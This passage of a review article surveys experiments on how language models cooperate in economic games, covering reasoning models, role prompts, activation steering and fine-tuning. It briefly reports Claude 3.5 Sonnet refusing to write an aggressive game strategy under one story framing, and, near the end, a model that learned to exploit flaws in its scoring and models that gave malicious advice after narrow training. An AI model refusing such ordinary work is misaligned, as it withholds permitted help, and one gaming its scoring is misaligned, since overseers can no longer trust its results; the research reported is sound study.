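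| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: cooperation | Dictator game: share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash-Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, with extended thinking | 100%, 0% | 64%, 0% | 50%, 10% |

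Cooperation fell with extended reasoning in every pair of models and every game, but by very different amounts. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude's choices barely changed, while Qwen went from always cooperating to never cooperating. The effect of reasoning therefore varies between models, and it seems to depend partly on each developer's training. Models can also defect without extended reasoning, as DeepSeek-V3 did in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

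Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning models favour individual rationality. This conclusion fits the models' choices in the first two games better than their choices in the others. In the dictator game, a player who cares only about points gives nothing, but R1 gave away more than a quarter and o1 gave nothing in only 16 per cent of trials.

Reasoning models did not consistently punish less in the punishment games. In one game, the model sees a player gain 30 points by making another lose 50, and can give up points of its own to remove 30 from the first player. Punishing earns the model nothing. The reasoning model o1 punished in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4o. But R1, also a reasoning model, punished in all 100 trials, compared with 95 for V3, even though R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game.

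### Reasoning models in groups

Li and Shirado also ran ten-round public goods games with every mix of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four. Four players who always contribute gain a total of 4,000 points over ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 on average, and groups of four o1 agents gained 740.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. If two of the four players contribute their 100 points, the pool of 200 doubles and everyone receives 100, so the contributors finish the round with 100 points and the others with 200. But GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed slightly more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and settled below 50 per cent. Li and Shirado note that o1 does not defect unconditionally, since it responds to what others do. Groups still earned less with each additional o1 agent.

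*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined one of two groups and chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. In one group, members could also spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. If nobody used rewards or punishments, each copy earned 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

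The table counts an agent as free-riding when it contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
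| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. Only Llama matched the average of 18.3 tokens that people contributed in the experiment that inspired the game. But the ordinary and reasoning models also differ in training, and within a single model, o3-mini, the average contribution rose as reasoning effort increased from low to high.

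Despite higher contributions, o3-mini's groups at high effort earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or used sanctions. Punishment is the likely reason, because each token spent on it leaves the two players with four fewer tokens in total. At high effort, o3-mini handed out almost nine punishments for every ten rewards, compared with about two at low effort. The ordinary models mostly used rewards, which transfer tokens between players without changing the total.

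### Defection as the correct answer

These results may show that reasoning models are better at solving the problem, not that they are less willing to cooperate. If the prompt for a one-round prisoner's dilemma asks for as many points as possible, defection is the right answer, so a model that cooperates has made a mistake.

This reply applies most clearly to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which told six models to maximise their own points in the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. In a single round of each, all the recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on or off, defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in three of the games and about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game.

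GPT-4o's higher cooperation rate is weak evidence of goodwill, because in some answers the model recognised that one action was better whatever the others did, then randomised its choice to "stay unpredictable". The recent models' low rates are equally weak evidence of selfishness, because those models were following instructions.

The reply is less convincing for the other experiments. Li and Shirado left open whether there would be more rounds, and if there were, cooperating now might bring benefits later. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal, and in one of their two groups an agent that contributed little risked punishment in the same round.

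A better test is whether models cooperate once cooperation serves their own interests. Tewolde and colleagues added four kinds of mechanism to the same games:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners each round but see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
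- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so that nobody can exploit a player who delegates.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

In the study's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, mutual defection earns each player 1, and a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator gets 0. A contract requiring anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Defecting against a cooperator would earn 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 2. Cooperating against a defector would earn 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting would earn 1 because the two transfers cancel out.

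The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table rescales payoffs so that players earn 0 if everyone defects and 100 if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning on | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 13 | 9 | −13 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23 | 9 | 15 | 26 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | 20 | 28 | 34 |
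| Repetition | 59 | 65 | 63 | 50 |
| Mediation | 70 | 85 | 87 | 24 |
| Contracts | 80 | 114 | 106 | 45 |

Gemini's scores can exceed 100 because contracts let one player pay another. It did about equally well with and without reasoning, so its success did not depend on a written chain of thought. GPT-4o was the most cooperative model in the dilemma without added mechanisms, but it lacked the skill to make cooperation work when they were added. It earned the least under repetition, mediation and contracts, and it often failed to delegate to the mediator even when delegating was in its interest.

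The recent models' most common reasons for cooperating under these mechanisms were self-interest and strategic equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. Average payoffs rose to 99 or 100 under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2 without a mechanism. Capable models can therefore sustain cooperation when the rules reward it. Reputation was much less effective, even though the study includes a proof that it can also support full cooperation among rational players.

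### Reasoning with a long record

*The Memory Curse* tests the effect of reasoning when cooperation should benefit the players even without contracts or mediators. Copies of seven open models played four games for up to 500 rounds. The prompts specified a 99 per cent chance of another round and instructed the models to maximise their long-run total. The models could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. In the main experiment, they reasoned in up to 500 words before choosing an action, while in a second version they gave only the action.

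The table shows the published cooperation rates averaged over the seven models, first without reasoning and then with it. In the traveler's dilemma, only the highest of four possible claims counts as cooperation.

| Game | No visible rounds | 2 visible rounds | 80 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 97%, 43% | 100%, 98% | 89%, 87% |
| Public goods | 49%, 14% | 75%, 78% | 56%, 51% |
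| Traveler's dilemma | 57%, 31% | 64%, 74% | 57%, 39% |
| Trust game | 3%, 4% | 62%, 58% | 40%, 23% |
| All four | 52%, 23% | 75%, 77% | 60%, 50% |

Reasoning more than halved cooperation when models had no record of earlier rounds, much as it did in the one-shot experiments. When they could see two earlier rounds, reasoning made almost no difference on average. Gemma 3 12B, for example, cooperated in 3 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it reasoned without a record, and in every round when it reasoned with at least one earlier round visible. Reasoning models may need evidence about their partner before they cooperate.

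With 80 visible rounds, reasoning lowered cooperation by about 10 points on average. Cooperation also fell without reasoning, so reasoning worsened the memory curse but did not cause it. Liu and colleagues later found that the curse is stronger after post-training, which fits this pattern because base models may make less use of the record of past rounds.

The averages don't show how much the models differ. Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 100 to 7 per cent when it reasoned with 80 visible rounds, but the model cooperated fully in the other three games with or without reasoning. The researchers highlight drops of this size by choosing each model's most affected game. In the public goods game, reasoning raised Gemma's contribution rate from 0 to 53 per cent.

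The comparison is less reliable than it looks. The two GPT-OSS models had been trained to reason before answering, so they may have done so even when told to give only an action. The results without reasoning also seem anomalous when three rounds were visible. Gemma's public goods contributions were 79 per cent, compared with zero when either two or five rounds were visible, and Llama 3.3's trust-game cooperation was 61 per cent, compared with 100. Both figures are much closer to the results with reasoning, so the researchers may have mixed up some runs.

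### The proposed cause of the memory curse

The researchers argue that a long record lowers cooperation because it fills up with defections and draws the models' reasoning away from future gains. To separate the record's content from its length, they kept 80 rounds in the trust-game prompt but replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama 3.3's cooperation rose from 7 to 97 per cent, Gemma's from 10 to 84, and Mistral 7B's only from 35 to 45.

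This shows that prompt length alone does not cause the collapse. But the invented record also portrays a trustworthy partner, and a player who simply reciprocates would cooperate more after reading it. The result therefore does not show that the original response to defections was an error.

As further evidence, the researchers counted words in the models' written reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50 per cent of the relevant words where cooperation had stayed high at every record length, and 34 per cent elsewhere. But the forward-looking list included terms for mutual and continued cooperation, which models that are already cooperating will naturally use. The count therefore cannot establish whether the forward-looking reasoning or the cooperation came first.

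A fine-tuning experiment tests the direction of causation more directly. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its contributions rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent. Its cooperation in the trust game, which was not in the training data, rose from 35 to 100 per cent. The researchers selected examples for their reasoning, not their final choice, but 98 per cent of those that passed the filter ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught Mistral to cooperate in general, whether or not it improved its foresight.

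### Capability or training

The memory experiment also weakens the argument that defection is the correct answer. In its three-player public goods game, each player earns 1.5 points a round if all contribute and 1 if none does. A player who stops contributing while the others continue earns 2 points that round. If the others then stop for good, contributing throughout earns at least as much on average as defecting when the chance of another round is at least (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1) = 1/2, and the stated chance was 99 per cent. But GPT-OSS-120B contributed only 4 per cent of the time when it reasoned with 80 visible rounds, and earned about 1.02 points a round. Defecting may have been its best response once its partners had stopped contributing, but the group had failed at the task in the prompt.

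These results count against the idea that more capable models are simply more cooperative. A narrower explanation, that better reasoning moves models towards the choices the payoffs favour, fits the single-round games and the success of contracts. It does not explain why reasoning lowered cooperation in long games where all players could have earned more by continuing to cooperate.

The results fit just as poorly with the claim that post-training makes models nice. Reasoning training is part of post-training, and OpenAI's post-training produced both GPT-4o, which almost always cooperated in Li and Shirado's games, and o1, which rarely did. Training for agreeable conversation and training for correct answers may have different effects on cooperation.

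Switching off a model's reasoning does not remove the effects of reasoning training. Gemini 3 Flash defected in single-round games even with reasoning off, and Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning from earlier ones. If so, the difference between the two settings understates what reasoning training has changed. Separating the effect of this training from the effect of reasoning during a game requires checkpoints from before and after the training, and the few that Liu and colleagues tested gave mixed results. Reinforcement learning on mathematics nearly eliminated DeepSeekMath's public goods contributions but barely changed Nemotron-Cascade's average cooperation.

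## Changing the persona by prompt or steering

Researchers can change the character a model plays without changing its parameters. If adding one sentence to the prompt moves cooperation across most of its range, the model can already both cooperate and defect, so its usual cooperation rate does not reflect a limit on its capability. If prompting cannot get the model to adopt some roles fully, training may have given it a default that the prompt only partly overrides.

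Neither inference necessarily holds. A role prompt can give away the answer, since a model told that it cares only about its own payoff has little left to work out when it divides money. A model can also fail to get the results its role calls for because it plays badly or the other player prevents it. Adopting a role on request is also a form of obedience, which post-training encourages.

### How far a role moves the choice

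Phelps and Russell wrote 15 role prompts for GPT-3.5, three for each of five groups. One of the competitive roles was a ruthless equities trader, and one of the altruistic roles was a selfless philanthropist. To avoid relying on one phrasing, they combined each role with 30 random variations in details such as the action labels, their order and the use of capital letters.

The resulting players faced four programs in a six-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $7, $5, $3 and $0. One program always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit for tat with different opening moves. The players also made one decision in the dictator game. The table gives averages over all three releases of GPT-3.5.

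| Role | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Dictator game: share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The roles had a large effect in both games, but selfish players cooperated far more in the dilemma than they gave in the dictator game. A selfish player has a reason to cooperate with some partners in the dilemma, whereas giving in the dictator game earns nothing. For example, against a tit-for-tat partner that opens with cooperation, a player who cooperates in all six rounds earns $30, while one who always defects earns $7 + 5 × $3 = $22. The higher rate of cooperation therefore need not mean that GPT-3.5 resisted the role.

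The cooperative role also made GPT-3.5 respond more to its partner's behavior. In the June 2023 release, the odds that a player with this role cooperated were about six times as high with a partner that always cooperated as with one that always defected. The ratio was about three in the control group and below two for players with the selfish role. The cooperative role seems to have encouraged reciprocity as well as general agreeableness.

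Newer models follow roles more closely. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model in games where a player chooses between two fixed divisions of money. They prompted each model to care only about fairness between the players, only about their total payoff, or only about its own payoff. For example, if one option gives the model 600 and the other player 300, and the second gives the model 500 and the other player 700, a selfish player should choose the first. A player who wants either the largest total or the smallest gap should choose the second.

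The models nearly always made the choice their role implied. DeepSeek and Llama 3 were among the few exceptions, as they did not choose the more equal outcome in a game where doing so would have been spiteful.

When given no role, the models chose differently from people and from one another. Llama 3 tended to favour its own payoff, and the other three the larger total. People were often divided, with 52 per cent choosing one option in one game. Horton and colleagues note that the original experiment was almost certainly in the models' training data, so training on descriptions of human behaviour was not enough to reproduce it.

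A mixture of roles came closer to human behaviour than models without a role. Horton and colleagues chose the proportions of fair, selfish and total-maximising agents that best matched people's choices in six games, then tested the mixture on two-stage games. For every model, a little over half the agents were selfish and most or all of the rest maximised the total. The mixture roughly halved the average squared error, from 0.182 to 0.094. The typical error fell from about 43 percentage points to 31, so the mixture is evidently a better stand-in for a varied population than one default character, but still not a very good one.

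Roles can also exaggerate the differences between people. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard to play trust games as selfish or unselfish players. Both players start with 12 points. The sender can transfer 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, the transfer triples, and the receiver can return any part of its total.

For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment with 82 women. They classed participants as selfish if they gave away less than 5 of 50 units in a dictator game, and as unselfish if they gave at least 15. The table shows the one-shot results, with some figures calculated from published percentage differences.

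| Player | Share sent: selfish, unselfish | Share returned: selfish, unselfish |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 23%, 73% | 7%, 50% |
| Claude | 20%, 87% | 0%, 38% |
| Bard | 49%, 66% | 17%, 37% |
| People | 49%, 66% | 18%, 20% |

Bard matched people as a sender, but ChatGPT-4 and Claude exaggerated the difference between "selfish" and "unselfish" players. People who had been selfish in the dictator game still sent about half their points, and they returned almost as much as the unselfish group. The comparison is loose because nobody had asked these people to play a role.

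Ou and colleagues estimate that changing the persona affected choices about 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model. Their sample is weaker than its size suggests because each request had a chatbot play both sides of 30 one-shot games, so the 600 to 700 games in each condition came from little more than 20 requests. The chatbots also played without a persona before they received one, which may have led them to exaggerate the difference.

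### Where the default lies

If training has made the default character cooperative, a model without a persona should play much like one told to cooperate. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were prompted to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a program, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds.

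With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with one another in every round, its neutral strategies in 99 per cent of rounds, and its aggressive strategies in only 30 per cent. Against aggressive opponents, the neutral strategies cooperated slightly more often than the cooperative ones (42 per cent compared with 37 per cent). Both kinds usually cooperated in the first round and then played something like tit for tat.

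Willis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning models to match human values may have produced this cooperative bias, but they did not test that explanation. A simpler one is that tit for tat is a well-known answer to this problem and scores well in long matches, so a model with no particular disposition to cooperate could have written the same strategy. The neutral and cooperative strategies also became less alike when Claude criticised and rewrote them. Pairs of cooperative strategies then scored 2.86 points a round and pairs of neutral ones scored 2.50, where constant mutual cooperation scores 3.

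In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other cannot respond, so the giver has no strategic reason to be generous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B divide 100 units. It gave away an average of 49.1 per cent when one word in the prompt gave it a generous persona and 22.1 per cent when that word gave it a selfish one. With no persona it gave 46.4 per cent, close to its generous average. People give about 28 per cent on average, so the model's default looks generous by comparison.

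GPT-3.5 behaved differently by default. In Phelps and Russell's dictator game, the control group gave 18 per cent, only a third of the way from the selfish average to the altruistic one. The prompt said that the goal was to earn money for oneself, so a model that was helpful in the sense of obedient should have given little. The control group may therefore have resembled the cooperative group in the repeated dilemma partly because reciprocity is profitable there.

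Phelps and Russell excluded games in which GPT-3.5 refused to play or gave an invalid choice, which adds some uncertainty. Their published counts imply that they excluded about 15 per cent of the control group's dilemma games but only 4 per cent of the cooperative group's.

### The "helpful assistant" sentence

Many applications begin with a system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." A direct test of that sentence's effect would run the same model with and without it and change nothing else. Phelps and Russell could have run a similar test, because their three control prompts were that sentence, a line describing the player as a participant in a psychology experiment, and a blank. But their reported averages combine all three, and they put the sentence in the user's message instead of the system prompt. The other persona experiments described above do not report the comparison either.

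Phelps and Russell argue that a model has no intrinsic character. They think hidden text at the start of a conversation (the system prompt) typically creates the helpful assistant, and that other text could create a different character. GPT-3.5 changed roles easily, which supports their view. But the models Affonso tested differed widely in cooperation even without a system prompt. Even if removing the prompt made no difference, post-training could have built the assistant persona into the model's parameters.

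### Roles that models resist

The clearest case of resistance came up while Willis and colleagues were preparing their prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy when the prisoner's dilemma was replaced with a story about academic researchers who could share findings with a colleague or hide them. It stopped refusing when a similar story was set in commercial engineering. Since Claude could write aggressive strategies, its refusals probably came from training, but they depended on how the story presented aggression. Many people think it is wrong to hide results from a fellow scientist, while commercial secrecy is ordinary.

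Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, looked for subtler resistance in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Here, a rejection led to another round, and both players got nothing if they had not agreed after five rounds. Six models played 2,700 games in total as greedy, fair or selfless agents.

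The researchers set a target for each role, based on earlier findings about people. A greedy proposer should start by asking for at least 70 per cent of the money, and a greedy responder should hold out for at least 60 per cent. A selfless proposer should ask for no more than 30 per cent, and a selfless responder should accept 40 per cent or less. Fair players should split the money equally.

Both greedy and selfless agents fell short of their targets, although they almost always picked a strategy that matched their role, such as proposing greedily. Yadav and colleagues established that strategies matched roles in an October 2026 correction, after finding that their original analysis had included combinations of role and strategy that never occurred. They suspect that fine-tuning on human preferences keeps the agents from fully acting out extreme strategies.

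If so, the training seems to favour moderation or equal splits rather than kindness, because training that only made models kind should interfere with greed but not selflessness. Pairs of fair agents also had the least trouble, reaching agreement in every game.

The game itself may explain part of the shortfall. If a greedy proposer insists on 70 per cent, a greedy responder can get at most 30 per cent, and both get nothing if neither gives way. Pairs of greedy agents reached a deal in 93.7 per cent of games, so they must often have compromised. When two selfless agents play and the proposer keeps only 30 per cent, the responder has to take 70 per cent, far above its own target. An agent can therefore miss its target without resisting its role. The proposers' opening offers are better evidence of resistance, because the other player has not yet responded.

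### Generosity without skill

A persona can change how much a model gives without improving how it responds to a partner. In the six-round trust game that Ou and colleagues used as their benchmark, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 percentage points when the receiver had returned 10 points more. ChatGPT-4 raised its transfer by 0.3 points without a persona, 1.1 as a selfish player and 0.4 as an unselfish one. Claude sent about 2 points less after a more generous return, whatever its persona.

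ChatGPT-4 did somewhat better with a persona when a die roll could end the game early, but its response was still about a tenth of people's. GPT-3.5 had shown much clearer reciprocity in its cooperative role. The difference may come from the set-up, because Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 a partner that followed a fixed program, whereas the chatbots in the trust games wrote both sides.

A cooperative attitude also did not protect Claude's strategies from errors. Willis and colleagues repeated their matches with a 10 per cent chance that any move would be switched to its opposite. Pairs of Claude's cooperative strategies earned 2.07 points a round, down from 2.99 without errors and below the 2.25 that two players would earn by tossing coins.

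Tit for tat has a known weakness here, since one accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations. Claude's neutral strategies did slightly better, at 2.31 points. Its cooperative strategies reached 2.51 when the prompt first asked Claude to plan for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation. The cooperative instruction had already made Claude inclined to cooperate, but Claude wrote more forgiving strategies only when the problem looked less like a textbook game.

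### Steering the model from inside

Activation steering tries to change the character without describing it in the prompt. A researcher gives the model pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait of interest, such as "generous" and "selfish", and averages the differences in its activations to get a direction, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did for cooperation. The researcher then returns to a neutral prompt and adds a multiple of that direction while the model writes its answer:

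h′ = h + αf

Here h is the original activation, f is the direction and α sets the strength. A positive α should make the model more generous, and a negative α more selfish. If behaviour changes as predicted, the direction influences the choice rather than just correlating with it.

Zhang and colleagues used a more selective version of this method on Llama 3.1 8B. Activations mix many signals, so the researchers first separated them with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active features. These features often have a recognisable meaning. The team kept the 2,048 features whose activity differed most between the generous and selfish prompts, 0.024 per cent of the total. Most were in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20 of 32.

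They then sorted these features by the kind of task that activated them. 327 were more active in quick associative and emotional judgements, 328 were more active in problems that need several steps of reasoning, and the remaining 1,393 fell in between. They call the first two groups System 1 and System 2, after a distinction in psychology, but say that the labels do not imply human-like thought.

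The researchers used activation patching to find out which features mattered. They kept the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the reasoning-related features lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the same size from the unsorted features lowered it by 0.6 points. The opposite swap, which put values from the generous prompt into the selfish one, raised giving in a similar pattern.

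The features' content also bears on whether a friendly assistant persona drives generosity. Zhang and colleagues checked which words each feature made more likely. Some promoted words about strategy, such as "zero" and "minimal" for self-interest or "split" and "equal" for fairness. Others promoted emotional words, such as "hate" or "fun". Changing the strategy features shifted the gifts substantially, while changing the emotional ones had little effect. At least in this model, giving seems to depend more on ideas about how to divide money than on a warm tone.

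The team combined the two sorted groups into one steering direction and applied it without a persona. Stronger positive steering moved gifts towards an equal split, and stronger negative steering moved them towards zero. The same direction also worked in games the team had not used to find it. As the investor in a trust game, Llama handed over 16.4 per cent of its endowment without steering, 43.2 per cent with positive steering and 2.8 per cent with negative steering. Contributions in a public goods game moved the same way.

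However, "altruism" may be the wrong name for the direction. In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both the offers Llama made and the smallest offer it would accept. A purely generous responder would accept less, so the higher minimum suggests a preference for equal treatment. That preference would also explain why positive steering led to equal splits in the dictator game.

Alternatively, steering may simply have made the model name larger sums. Zhang and colleagues used three reasoning puzzles to test whether steering affected numbers in general, and the answers barely changed. This is reassuring, but a puzzle with one correct answer is less likely to reveal such a shift than a free choice of amount.

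The transfer between games is good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B has a shared internal basis for several kinds of social choice. It is more persuasive than the cooperation direction that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found in Llama 3 8B, which did not generalize to other prompts. But Zhang and colleagues steered an instruction-tuned model, so they cannot tell whether its features came from human text or from post-training. A first test would be to apply the same direction to the base model. If it had the same effect there, post-training probably did not create the mechanism, although it could still have changed how strongly the model uses it by default.

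## Fine-tuning models to be more or less prosocial

Steering Llama's activations changed how much it gave away but could not show which part of its training had made it generous. Fine-tuning experiments come closer to showing this because they vary the training itself. Researchers train copies of one model on different material and compare how the copies play. The copies have the same size, pretraining and earlier post-training, so a consistent difference between them must come from the added training.

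### Designing the comparison

The training sets should differ in only one respect, unlike the forward-looking examples in *The Memory Curse*, which nearly all ended in cooperation.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a closer match. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o for a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. One version learned to play as a purely self-interested agent, the other as *homo moralis*, a type from behavioural economics that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. If κ is the weight on that thought, *homo moralis* maximises

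(1 − κ) × its actual payoff + κ × its payoff if both players made the same choice

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, so cooperating is at least as good when κ ≥ 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is at least as good when κ ≥ 1/3. The researchers calculated each type's best choices and used them as the training answers. They gave both types the same beliefs about other players, so only their preferences differed.

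Chance also affects training, for example through the order of the examples. Training several copies on the same data with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. The researcher also needs to test the starting model, and ideally a copy trained for the same amount on neutral material, because any fine-tuning can make a model worse at following rules.

Finally, the tests should include tasks the model was not trained on. A model trained to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma may do so in testing only because it has memorised an answer.

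### Rewarding moral choices

Tennant and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with rewards that explicitly encode moral principles. They based one kind of reward on utilitarianism, which judges an action by its consequences, and another on deontological ethics, which judges the action itself. RLHF leaves such principles implicit in people's ratings.

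Utilitarian and deontological rewards can teach different behaviour. If a utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, cooperating with a cooperator earns 6 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 5 instead of 2, so the training favours cooperation whatever the partner does. A deontological reward might instead penalise defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. The model can then retaliate against defectors without penalty, which matters if some partners are hostile. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses another form of reinforcement learning to train cooperation that holds up against defectors.

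Tennant and colleagues found that the learned moral principles carried over to other games. *MoralReason* (2025), which proposes training on moral reasoning, argues that this is weak evidence of generalisation because those games were similar to the training game and the training was long. The objection is fair, since many two-player games offer the same kind of choice between two labelled actions, and a model could do well on them by learning a simple habit that has little to do with morality. *MoralReason* also criticises both Tennant and colleagues' approach and the supervised approach for training only the final choice, which makes it hard to tell how the model reached it.

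### Rewarding points

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more selfish without directly rewarding selfishness. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. Defecting earns more against a partner that always cooperates, so the model learned to defect.

The researchers then gave the model three tests that were not part of the training. One was the dictator game, in which it had no opponent to outwit. Another measured social value orientation, the weight a player gives to other people's payoffs compared with its own. The third was a narcissism questionnaire. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than it had been before the training.

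The questionnaire matters most here because a model that had learned only to pick the option with the most points for itself would look selfish in the dictator game and on the social value test, but could not use that habit to answer questions about admiration and rivalry. Still, comparing the trained model with the untrained one does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. Separating them would require a second copy with the same amount of training and a different reward.

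Other experiments differ on how far the effects of narrow training spread. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report wide effects but say that many aspects of the mechanism remain unresolved. In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice about unrelated matters. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. It sometimes found new exploits in new environments, but otherwise its behaviour changed very little.

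Reinforcement learning can also increase cooperation. In the Nemotron-Cascade lineage that Liu and colleagues tested, cooperation rose after reinforcement learning on instruction following. The behavior that training rewards, and the setting in which it is rewarded, probably matter more than the training method.

### Training on descriptions of AI users

Both kinds of reward training teach a model how to act in a game. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested the more indirect influence of documents about people. These documents described why people use AI assistants and contained no games or instructions about how to behave.

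The researchers began with 1,625 ordinary uses of AI, drawn from public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. Another language model turned these into sets of four documents, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. The documents in a set shared an outline, a genre and the same invented names, but gave users different motives:

- **Prosocial:** users mainly want to help others.
- **Antisocial:** users mainly want to exploit others.
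- **Self-advancing:** users pursue their own goals by legitimate means.
- **Task-focused:** users just want to get the work done.

In one set, a product manager asks an AI assistant to help write a product strategy. In the prosocial version, she wants to make the product accessible to people with severe motor impairments. In the antisocial version, the manager wants to deceive executives about whether the product is feasible.

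For each of the four collections, Kumar and colleagues then trained three copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to predict the collection's text. Each collection had 12,358 training documents, or about 11 million words, and each copy went through its collection roughly three times. A run took about a day on one graphics processor. The team repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct.

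The copies came to endorse what they had read about users. Their estimates of users' motives still differed after a system message said their recent training had been false and asked what they really believed. Kumar and colleagues call these general expectations about users a social prior. Prosocial training also made Qwen more likely to describe the world as good and safe, and antisocial training made it less likely.

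### Trust in people and devices

To see whether these expectations affected choices, the researchers had the models play the sender in a trust game. The sender started with $10, and any amount it sent was tripled. Some prompts included a record of ten exchanges between the receiver and earlier partners. In others, a random device with the same record determined the return, and the receiver kept the rest. The table gives the average amount Qwen sent.

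| Who or what decides the return | Record | Prosocial training | Antisocial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | about $8.6 | $7.3 |
| An AI-assistant user | Generous | about $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial models distrusted people, especially the AI users described in the documents. A general reluctance to part with money does not explain this, because they sent the device as much as the prosocial models did after a generous record, and more than the prosocial models did after an exploitative one.

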